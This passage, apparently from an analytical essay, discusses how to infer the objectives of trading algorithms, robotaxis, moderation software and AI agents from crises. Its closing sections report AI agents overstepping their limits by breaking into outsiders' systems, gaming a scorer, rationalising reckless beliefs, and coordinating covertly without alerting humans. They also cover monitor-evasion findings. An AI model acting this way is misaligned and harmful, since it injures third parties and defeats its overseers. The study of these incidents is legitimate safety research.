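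The crash revealed a good deal about how much the funds had borrowed and how alike their portfolios were, but very little about what any of them was trying to achieve. A fund's losses depend on what it already holds, and funds with quite different aims may hold the same shares. Sales are choices, but a fund that has to repay a lender will sell whether it is trying to maximise this month's return or its clients' wealth over 30 years.

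### High-frequency traders in the Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, a large automated program rapidly sold futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Prices plunged and then recovered. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used detailed records of the kind Khandani and Lo had lacked: audit-trail data covering every transaction in these contracts that day and on the three days before. An earlier draft of the paper sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts into six categories, including high-frequency traders, slower intermediaries, and investors who mainly bought or mainly sold.

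High-frequency traders buy and sell constantly without holding much for long. In calm conditions, a trader might do this to keep the market orderly by always being ready to trade, or to make many small, quick profits. Heavy selling makes it possible to distinguish these objectives, at least roughly. A trader trying to keep the market orderly would buy more than usual as prices fell and hold what it bought, while a trader seeking quick profits would have no reason to take that risk.

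Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This counts against the idea that they were trying to support the market, though few people would have expected them to, since nobody had appointed them to do so. The finding is weaker evidence that they were pursuing quick profits, because a program that follows a fixed rule, or never detects that conditions are unusual, would also keep trading as before.

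Successive versions of the study describe the traders' part in the crash differently. The 2011 draft concludes that they did not trigger it but that their responses to the selling made prices more volatile. The 2014 draft says that they contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. The later version emphasises that their trading pattern did not change during the crash. All three can be true, because behaviour that does little harm on a normal day may do much more in a falling market. Only the last bears on the traders' objectives, because it compares their choices before and during the shock, while the other two concern their effect on prices.

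### Traders that learn to collude

The algorithms of 2007 and 2010 mostly followed strategies that people had designed, but newer trading programs can learn their own. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) describes a simulated market in which several programs with private information about an asset learn to trade by reinforcement learning, repeating what has been profitable. If they trade aggressively, they reveal their information through the price and compete away their profits. The programs learned to hold back, without any agreement or communication, and earned more than they would have under competition.

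The programs did so in two ways. When random trading was low and many other investors paid little attention to information, they used price-trigger strategies. Each program traded cautiously until the price suggested that another was trading aggressively, and then it retaliated. Under other conditions, including very noisy markets, the price is a poor guide to what other programs are doing. There, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned, which led them to avoid aggressive trading after a few bad results. Similarly, the Q-learning investors in the European Central Bank's redemption experiment learned to avoid staying in the fund after defaults. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a central-banking forum, calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

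Programs with price triggers and programs that have merely stopped trying aggressive trades can both show high profits and cautious trading, as can programs whose objective is joint profit. A shock could help to separate the first two. If an outsider places an order large enough to set off the triggers, and it moves the price as a greedy program would, programs with triggers should trade aggressively for a time, as the car manufacturers may have done in 1955. Programs that have merely stopped trying aggressive trades should barely react.

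Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement or intent. He has a point, since a program that avoids aggressive trades because of a few unlucky results doesn't fit the word well. But whichever word is used, investigators who find unusually high profits still have to decide whether the programs would respond to new conditions as a group that maximises joint profit would, and they can't tell from the profits alone.

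More capable programs may create the shocks themselves. Goldstein's slides describe newer work in which AI speculators plan ahead and learn to coordinate the path of prices. They inflate a bubble by buying together, then sell together, which causes a reversal much like a crash. Such a crash would fail the first condition for a natural experiment, because the systems under study caused it. It might still be informative, since programs with different objectives would time the reversal differently.

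Language models may also produce unstable markets. Devdiscourse's *AI traders replicate human bias and trigger market bubbles* (2026) reports on a study, *Dissecting AI Trading*, in which autonomous AI agents showed biases common among human investors and together generated bubbles and crashes under some conditions. Such agents might sell in a panic because their objective penalises losses, or because they absorbed the habit from human writing.

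### From narrow algorithms to general agents

The arguments about shifts and rotations apply to any system, because they depend only on whether two objectives lead to different choices. The statistical methods are harder to apply to AI agents. A rent-setting program recommends a price, its users want profit, and economists can estimate demand from the choices of tenants, who don't set the rent. An AI agent that writes code, sends messages and uses tools produces no comparable number. There is also no agreed model of how much each action benefits or harms the agent, so there is no implied markup to calculate.

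The list of rival objectives is also much less complete for a general agent. Calder-Wang and Kim could reasonably focus on own profit and joint profit, because landlords pay for the software to make money. A general agent may have been trained to satisfy users, complete tasks, follow rules and score well on tests. If investigators rejected one of these objectives, several others would remain, as N and E both remained once S was ruled out. The recession alone could not settle the question for rents, even with only two candidates and 14 years of data from thousands of buildings, so a single emergency seems unlikely to settle it for an agent with a dozen candidate objectives.

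The lessons apply best where firms give similar decisions to copies of the same general model. If hundreds of shops let one model set their prices, investigators could test whether it treats the other shops as rivals or partners, using much the same method that Calder-Wang and Kim applied to landlords. They would also need data on the prompts, since copies with different instructions may pursue different objectives.

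They would also have to reconsider which explanations are plausible. Dou and colleagues' simple programs could sustain high profits through a flaw in learning, so high profits among simple programs are weak evidence of a shared aim. A more capable model might notice that aggressive trading is profitable and correct the flaw, making that innocent explanation less likely. It could also more easily work out that its copies are setting the other prices, and hold back for that reason.

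## Can the system's response be separated from the human response?

If hundreds of shops let one model set their prices, many managers would take over in an emergency, some by changing prices by hand. Customers would rush to buy water and batteries, and the government might cap prices the same afternoon. The prices recorded that evening would depend on both the model and all these people, so investigators would have to work out the model's effect before drawing any conclusion about its objective.

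### Dividing up the change

Suppose the medicine allocator pursues S, which ignores unreported shortfalls. In the week when the supply falls to 700 doses and four of the 10 clinics can't report, it proposes 100 doses for each reporting clinic and 25 for each silent one. Staff know that the silent clinics are open, so they take 30 doses from each of the six reporting clinics and add 45 to each of the four silent ones. The shipment record shows 70 doses for every clinic, as N predicts. An investigator with only this record would wrongly reject S.

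The change in the record has up to three parts:

recorded change = direct response + response to people + edits by hand

Let f(c, h) be the system's order for a clinic when outside conditions are c and people's conduct is h, with 0 for normal and 1 for the crisis. Then

direct response = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

response to people = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0)

The hard quantity to find is f(1, 0), the order the system would place in a crisis if nobody reacted, because people nearly always do.

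The table applies this to a silent clinic that normally gets 100 doses.

| Objective and what people do | Direct response | Response to people | Edits by hand | Recorded delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, nobody reacts | −30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| S, staff add 45 doses | −75 | 0 | +45 | 70 |
| S, ministry sets a minimum of 70 | −75 | +45 | 0 | 70 |
| N, other clinics panic and over-order | −30 | −30 | 0 | 40 |

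In the last row, the six clinics that can still send messages hear about the shortage and request 150 doses each, although they need only 100. The allocator treats these requests as accurate, so it calculates a total need of 1,300 and spreads the shortfall of 600 evenly. Each silent clinic gets 40 doses, which is closer to the 25 expected under S than to the 70 expected under N. The effect is similar when the allocator wrongly assumes that a silent clinic has closed, but here the mistake comes from other clinics' inflated requests.

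In the row above it, the health ministry orders that every clinic get at least 70 doses. Only one division of the 700 doses obeys this rule, so the allocator's objective makes no difference. A new rule or penalty introduced during the crisis can hide an objective even from someone who sees everything the system proposed.

People also decide afterwards what to record. A pharmacist in a hurry may write down the final shipment but not the original proposal, and someone who broke a rule to help a clinic may prefer not to record it. Other automated systems cause similar problems. For example, a program that reroutes delivery lorries changes the conditions the allocator faces, sometimes within seconds.

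### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked the road. One might infer that the cars' objective gives great weight to avoiding a crash and little or none to the harm of blocking other people.

But how long the cars stood still depended partly on how quickly people answered their requests for help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) adds that a car that asks for confirmation waits until somebody answers. Some lights had failed by noon, and the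 company reports no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

A backlog can turn short stops into long ones without any change in how the cars behave. Suppose remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute and the cars send 40. After 10 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait more than three minutes for an answer. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, took a similar view in Fortune (2025). He called the episode an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars.

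The city's account suggests that the backlog did not cause every problem. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately.

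Other conditions changed around the time of the surge. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m., and the streets were increasingly congested. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, which may have slowed contact between cars and staff. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society drew attention to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. One unanswered request could therefore have held up several cars that had not requested help.

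The withdrawal of the cars is even weaker evidence about their objective, because people made that decision, whether Waymo acted on its own judgement or at Mayor Daniel Lurie's request. Waymo had started returning some of the cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. Lurie said he phoned a Waymo chief executive that day to ask for the cars' immediate removal, according to an article carried by Lightsource.

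Slow answers from remote staff are thus a good explanation for many of the long stops in the evening, but the published figures don't show how many stops they caused. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area, and notes that these include ordinary traffic delays. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, points out that Waymo has not disclosed how many requests there were, how long responses took or how many cars stalled while waiting for an answer. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars at the city's hearing in March. The Voice of San Francisco reports a staff of about 70 remote assistants.

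Even a complete breakdown of the delays might reveal little about the cars' objective. Asking for confirmation was the car's own response to uncertainty, but people had designed the protocol that made it wait for the answer. Under that protocol, a car would have waited whether its objective gave no weight to blocking the road or a great deal.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In 2020 YouTube sent many of its video reviewers home because of the pandemic. Unlike the blackout, this seems to show an automated system operating without humans.

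Normally, YouTube's software flags videos that may break the rules, and people then judge them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. In 2020, the company began letting its software remove many more videos without human review, and April to June was the first full quarter under this arrangement. The removal count comes from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the appeal and reinstatement counts come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

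| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The software seems to have removed videos much more readily than the people who used to check its work. A natural conclusion is that its objective was to catch every harmful video, no matter how many harmless ones it also removed.

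But YouTube changed its policy at the same time. With fewer reviewers, it chose, in its own words, to "cast a wider net" rather than limit removals to what they could still check. It knew this would remove some harmless videos. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

This choice could have raised the error rate even if the software's judgements stayed the same. Suppose the software gives 1,000 videos a 90% chance of breaking the rules and another 1,000 a 60% chance, and that both estimates are accurate. If YouTube removes only the first group, 100 of the 1,000 removals are wrong, or 10%. If it removes both groups, 500 of the 2,000 removals are wrong, or 25%. The company's choice of threshold causes the extra mistakes, so they are evidence of the company's priorities.

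The appeals are also difficult to compare. YouTube stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a creator's account) for most videos removed without human review, which gave creators less reason to appeal. It also assigned extra resources to appeals, and people stuck at home may have uploaded different kinds of videos. A cleaner test would have kept the old threshold for a random sample of videos and removed only the human check. Reviewers' decisions on flagged videos in an ordinary quarter, before the policy changed, may be better evidence about the software because they show which of its flags people rejected.

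### The outages of November 2026

More recent outages have affected AI systems that do more than flag videos. On November 12, 2026, Microsoft 365, a suite of office software, failed for users in many countries. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, lost access to emails, calendars and files, and that the connectors linking OpenAI's and Anthropic's services to Microsoft 365 also had problems.

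An agent that loses its connector halfway through a task might wait, tell the user, invent the missing data or look for another way to get access. Its choice could help distinguish an agent that aims to finish tasks from one that aims to stay within its permissions. But there is no known record of what deployed agents did in this outage. Like the studies of ChatGPT outages, the public accounts describe which services people lost. Operators may have private logs that would reveal more.

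Those logs would need careful reading because other machines were also reacting. According to a copy of an incident report by Microsoft (2026), a hidden software defect made servers unresponsive under load, and the service then redistributed traffic automatically. An agent that retried a minute later may have hit a different failure from the first.

Six days later, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and Waymo cars stalled again. This case illustrates how people can shape the evidence before a crisis begins. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an incident registry entry, reports Waymo's statement that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company had also updated its software after a car drove into a flooded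 road in May. People had thus decided how many cars would be out in the flood, and a car that stopped at floodwater may have been following the update.

### Recording what the system proposed

The simplest remedy is to record every proposal as well as every action. In the medicine example, a log with 25 as the proposal and 70 as the action would make the staff's edit obvious.

The log should also include the messages the system read and the rules it was under. Otherwise, an investigator would see that the allocator with objective N proposed 40 but wouldn't know about the panic orders behind the proposal. Engineers could also use these records to estimate f(1, 0) by rerunning a frozen copy of the system on the same week with normal requests (a form of resampling).

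For the robotaxis, the most useful log would record when each car requested help, when staff answered and when the car moved. This would separate waiting for staff from waiting for traffic, but it would not show what the car would have done if it could not ask staff for help. Waymo notes in its filing that, without an expert's review of each stop, it is not always certain that the car needed the remote help it got.

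Proposals can also mislead if the system has learned to predict corrections. Suppose an allocator with objective N has learned that staff take 30 doses from every reporting clinic and add 45 to every silent one, whatever it proposes. If its objective is best met when each clinic receives 70 doses, its best proposal is now 100 for each reporting clinic and 25 for each silent one. An allocator with objective S may propose the same amounts. The proposal log would suggest S and the shipment record would suggest N, but even together they could not establish which objective the system has. Proposals are better evidence the first time staff step in, before the system can have learned what they will do.

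### The minutes before people react

Investigators can also look at what the system did before anyone intervened. If the network fails on Monday morning and staff don't notice until Tuesday, their reactions can't have affected the orders the allocator sent at noon on Monday. The useful period begins when the system registers the change and ends when people react to it. This period may last a few seconds for a trading program and may not exist for an allocator that places orders once a week.

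Investigators can partly separate the two responses in the blackout by comparing the afternoon with the evening. In the afternoon, traffic lights were already dark but remote staff were still keeping up with requests. If Waymo's account of a mostly smooth afternoon is right, the comparison supports the view that the backlog caused many of the long stops. But the evening was also darker and more congested, which weakens the comparison, and remote staff were answering requests from the start, so the cars never acted without them. YouTube's figures are even less useful because each total combines everything that happened in a quarter.

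Reports from the public are a poor guide to these early minutes. Reports of the city's 42 incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. People report a stalled car when they notice it or lose patience, which may be long after it stopped. SFMTA also says its staff put running its own transit service ahead of writing reports, so the count is too low.

### Places where nobody intervened

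Staff may have time to correct only some of the system's decisions, and the rest show what it chose by itself. For example, if staff add doses to two of four silent clinics, the other two still get what the allocator proposed.

People intervene where something looks wrong, so the places they leave alone can be misleading. Under S, any division of the 100 leftover doses is equally good, so the allocator might propose 70 for one silent clinic and 10 for each of the other three. Staff would step in at the three clinics with 10 doses and leave the fourth alone. An investigator who looked only at the fourth clinic would see 70 doses and conclude that the system pursued N. Investigators can more safely rely on places that staff left alone for a reason unrelated to the system's choice, such as a broken telephone line. An operator could also randomly choose in advance which minor decisions staff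 will leave alone in an emergency, though not when a clinic is short of medicine.

It can be hard even to establish that nobody intervened. Waymo states that in over 96% of its 1,593 stops, the car eventually continued fully autonomously. But the state's definition of such a stop covers cars that can't proceed without outside help, including from remote staff. Nobody had to come and move the cars that continued, but many may have moved only after remote staff responded.

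Cars in another city may not provide a clean comparison either. If the same remote staff serve both cities, a surge of requests from San Francisco delays answers in both.

### Limits on what people could have done

When investigators have no log, no early period and no untouched site, they can still estimate how much people could have changed. Suppose the shipment record shows 70 doses at each of 10 clinics and the staff's edits are lost, but the staff had only one van, which could move 100 doses in total. They could have raised the average delivery to the four silent clinics by at most 25 doses, so the allocator's proposals for those clinics averaged at least 45. Under S the average would have been 25, and staff would have had to move 180 doses to raise it to 70. The investigator can therefore rule out S without knowing what the staff did. If the van could move 180 doses or more, the same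 record would be consistent with both objectives.

Waymo reported 1,593 long stops and more than 7,000 dark signals crossed, so at most about 23% of the crossings can have involved a long stop. The figures don't show how many of those stops were due to slow answers, which matters most here and could be anything from a small fraction to nearly all of them.

YouTube's appeals leave an even wider range of possible error rates. If every appeal was decided correctly, at least 161,000 of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes and at least 164,000 were not. Nobody appealed against the rest, so the true share of mistakes could be anywhere from 1.4% to 98.6%. Independent reviewers could have estimated it to within about three percentage points by checking 1,000 removals chosen at random, but their estimate would still have combined the effects of the software and the wider net.

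## What did the 2026 accidents with AI agents reveal about their motives?

The AI agents in the 2026 accidents worked for hours or days without anyone stepping in, so investigators did not have to separate the agents' choices from a human response. The accidents happened during tests of the agents' hacking ability at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. In each case, people set up the test incorrectly, which put the agents in conditions nobody had planned, and the agents then broke into outsiders' computer systems.

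Those mistakes were exogenous because the agents neither caused nor influenced them. But the agents did the damage themselves, whereas in an outage or a market crash investigators study how a system reacts to damage from elsewhere. Some agents also created the conditions that later agents faced, so only the original mistakes can serve as natural experiments. Investigators also had the agents' written reasoning, which nobody had for the trading funds of 2007, though an agent's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

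### Models told that they were in a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents involving three Claude models. Each was given a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information, called the flag. The prompt said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises.

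- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of software packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that it had mistaken for the fictional target.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down, searched for others and broke into a system belonging to an unrelated company.

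The models may have mistakenly believed that the targets were part of the exercise, and would have stopped had they known otherwise. Or they may have been willing to harm outsiders to complete the task. A model that is sure everything is simulated has no reason to hold back, whether or not it is willing to harm real outsiders, so the attacks alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

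In July, Anthropic favoured the explanation that the incidents were honest mistakes. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company was encouraged that the internal model, the newest of the three, had stopped after recognising a real company, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

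In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that revised this reading and added a fourth incident. Anthropic now found that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

### Why a stated belief is weak evidence

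Suppose that completing the task is worth 1 to a model, that harming a real outsider costs it c, and that it gives probability p to the target being real. If it weighs expected costs and benefits, it continues when

p × c < 1

A model that continues may care a great deal about outsiders but think they are very unlikely to be real, or it may think they are probably real and care little. An investigator who accepts the model's own estimate of p, the probability that they are real, can put an upper limit on c, how much the model cares about them. When Anthropic's researchers paused the Mythos 5 record and asked for this estimate, one reply was 5%, which implies that c is below 20. They then asked why it was going ahead, and it replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the real figure was 1% to 2% or less, which would allow c to be as high as 50 or 100.

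The environment had not changed between the two answers. If a model lowers p to justify a decision it has already made, its stated beliefs will always make its conduct look like an honest mistake. Investigators of the medicine allocator could explain almost any delivery by attributing suitable beliefs to it afterwards, and in this case the model may have supplied those beliefs itself.

### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

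A better test is to change the evidence about p and see whether the model acts differently. Anthropic did this by resampling. Its researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, edited what the model had just read, and had the same model continue from there many times. For longer continuations, another Claude model made up the computers' replies. An automated grader then judged whether each continuation included the harmful action. Resampling shows how often the model would have acted that way, which a single incident can't, and provides the comparison that a natural crisis often lacks.

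Signs that the target was real should make the attacks rarer if they were honest mistakes, but make no difference if the model was willing to harm outsiders. The table shows how often each model carried on. Anthropic measured this differently for each model, so the figures can be used to compare conditions but not to rank models.

| Model | Change to the record | Reruns in which it carried on |
|---|---|---|
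| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host is live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | About 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access is not permitted | About 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
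| Internal model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal model | A fictional company name | 100% |
| Internal model | A thought, inserted in its reasoning, that the setting is real | 0% |

The results for Mythos 5 fit neither an honest mistake nor indifference to outsiders well. The reruns started from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. Signs of reality, such as genuine-looking security certificates, raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it was just as likely to go ahead, which counts against an honest mistake. Yet an indifferent model would also have ignored the line stating that the host was live, and Mythos 5 never used its original route after reading that line. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

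Two intermediate explanations remain. One is that Mythos 5 gave outsiders a little weight. If evidence that the situation was real raised p to one half, a model with c between 1 and 2 would continue at that point but stop once it was certain. The other is that Mythos 5 gave outsiders considerable weight but kept p low by explaining the evidence away. Anthropic's diagnosis of recklessness and biased reasoning in effect combines the two.

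The decisive line may also have worked partly because the model had only just read it. In another test, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% after three turns, though the outsiders were equally real in each case. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a tendency to continue whatever one is doing is part of the planner, not the objective. Every rerun also began with a long record of the model's earlier actions, so resampling may overstate how readily it would start such an attack from scratch.

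### A mistake about permission

In answer to follow-up questions, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of cases that its target was a real company, and in 75% that it had authorisation to access the system. It usually supposed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers, because the site was reachable from the exercise's network.

Evidence about permission therefore affected Opus 4.7's behavior much more than further evidence that the company was real, which made almost no difference. Someone who had tested only the evidence that the company was real would have concluded that Opus 4.7 didn't care about harming outsiders. Resampling can reveal a motive only if the investigators have thought of the belief that matters and edited the evidence for it.

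The mistake was still careless. Opus 4.7 questioned the site's ownership or its own authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it had no such permission.

### A lucky stop and a broken exit

The internal model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, but it now looks like luck. When researchers reran the model from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5% of cases. If each block of 10 actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would still have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

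The model responded to evidence about whether its setting was real. It never stopped when the company's name was fictional, and it always stopped when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the setting was real. It also stopped in 14% of reruns when they used a neutral opening, so interrupting its reasoning may have had some effect by itself. When the evidence clearly showed that the setting was real, the model never attacked the real targets, but it always looked for simulated ones instead.

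Researchers also told the model that it could use a command to end a broken task without penalty if it gave a good reason. When they reran the task from the point where its original target disappeared, the model used the command within four turns every time. When they started from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it used the command within 10 turns in 40% of reruns.

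The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had a command for giving up, but the command was broken by a fault. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to give up eight times in all, and then broke into an outsider's system before it ran out of budget. It had tried to stop, and the fault had removed the easiest way to do so, but an observer who saw only the attack would take its persistence for a strong desire to finish the task. The fault doesn't excuse the attack. Anthropic, which has studied this incident less closely, found no point at which the model questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission.

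### Whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote

Anthropic also tried to find out whether Mythos 5 really thought it was in a simulation. Researchers took each piece of computer output from the incident and showed it on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. For the internal model, the figures were 66% and 31% during the period when it was debating the question.

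This gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Unlike the copies, the model had read a prompt stating that there was no internet access, so it may reasonably have interpreted the same evidence differently. Training could also have made the mistake easier to make. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so concluding that an environment isn't real has usually been correct. If the model started with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, evidence 100 times as likely on the real internet would still leave the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of a simulation.

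But a strong starting assumption can't explain why the model doubted that assumption less as evidence accumulated that the systems were real. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It later jumped to about 40%, just after the system replaced the model's long record with a summary. The model's answers evidently depended on how much of its earlier reasoning was in its context.

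The model's answers to other follow-up questions were inconsistent. When it acknowledged some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to claiming certainty that everything was simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or limited its actions. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when researchers told it that its answer was a private note that operators wouldn't read. This difference suggests that it withheld some doubts from people, though Anthropic notes that the effect isn't large and that wording influenced many of the answers.

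Mythos 5 also never tested systematically whether the internet was real. The internal model did so at length, though it reached the wrong conclusion. A model that cared about outsiders and was unsure about this would have had good reason to check, as the allocator does under N when a clinic falls silent.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model had unstated doubts about being in a simulation. They used a tool that converts the model's internal activity into a written description. The model mentioned the simulation at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these the description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Such tools can produce false descriptions. Some descriptions also referred to the model as "building a justification for continuing", but this may just be an accurate description of the text it was writing. Anthropic considers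 this evidence inconclusive on its own.

Mythos 5's stated belief was persuasive, whether or not it was sincere. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the record of the incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed it.

### Replicas of the accident

Anthropic then built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

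Anthropic advises caution about these rates. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in ordinary use. The models also took harmful actions only when they had correctly described the situation as fake in some way.

The replicas reveal less about motives when a model recognizes that they are simulations. A model that would never harm a real person may still attack a target that it correctly believes to be simulated, so a high rate of severe actions is compatible with both of the original explanations. The difference between models is more informative. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to take severe actions when they did.

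The ranking of models depends on the situation. When Anthropic placed Opus 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, but it almost never held back when placed at the point where the internal model began attacking its neighbours. A separate test measured whether models would try to leave a closed environment during ordinary programming work. Anthropic names Mythos 5 as the worst, at 59%, but its own chart shows 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

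### Impossible tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's accident involved far more agents and a different pair of competing objectives. On July 7, the company began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a flag. According to the benchmark's developers, about 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI had therefore unintentionally given many agents an impossible task.

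An agent may aim to solve its task as set, or it may aim to get a passing score. If the task is solvable, solving it achieves both aims. If the task is impossible, an agent that wants to solve it can only keep trying or report failure, while an agent that wants a passing score has reason to look for another way to get one. The error separated solving the task from getting a passing score, much as a network failure separates a clinic's shortage from what the weekly report shows.

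Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Agents that were supposed to be isolated, usually ones with impossible tasks, found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 eventually took part, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

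Within hours of setting up this message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer. That search led them to attack Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the scoring worked.

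This is good evidence that many of the agents valued a passing score more than a genuine solution. They already had the flags, and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, but they still lacked a way to make the scorer accept the answer. They were also mistaken about the scorer, because OpenAI ran no such check. An agent could have submitted its calculated flag and received full marks. That would also have been cheating, but it wouldn't have given the agents a reason to attack anyone else.

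Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

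The OpenAI agents' stated reasons deserve more trust than those of Mythos 5 because they were admissions, whereas Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real would excuse its conduct. One of the OpenAI agents wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators found that many agents recognised the attack as out of scope, but few limited their actions as a result. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

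### Agents that gave up their own score

Some behaviour doesn't fit the idea that each agent was only trying to get a passing score for itself. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn how the scorer worked.

Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the calculated flag, so they may have believed they had little to lose by the sacrifice. One with a very large budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were probably close to nothing. A cleaner test would be whether an agent that had not seen the flag and had a solvable task would still volunteer.

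The agents may therefore have been trying to help the whole group succeed. They may also have been following other agents' instructions. One researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, and 25 of the 100 agents in the sample had joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. An impossible task can help show whether an agent is trying to solve the task or to get a high score, but not whether it values its peers' scores or is following their instructions.

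### The missing comparison

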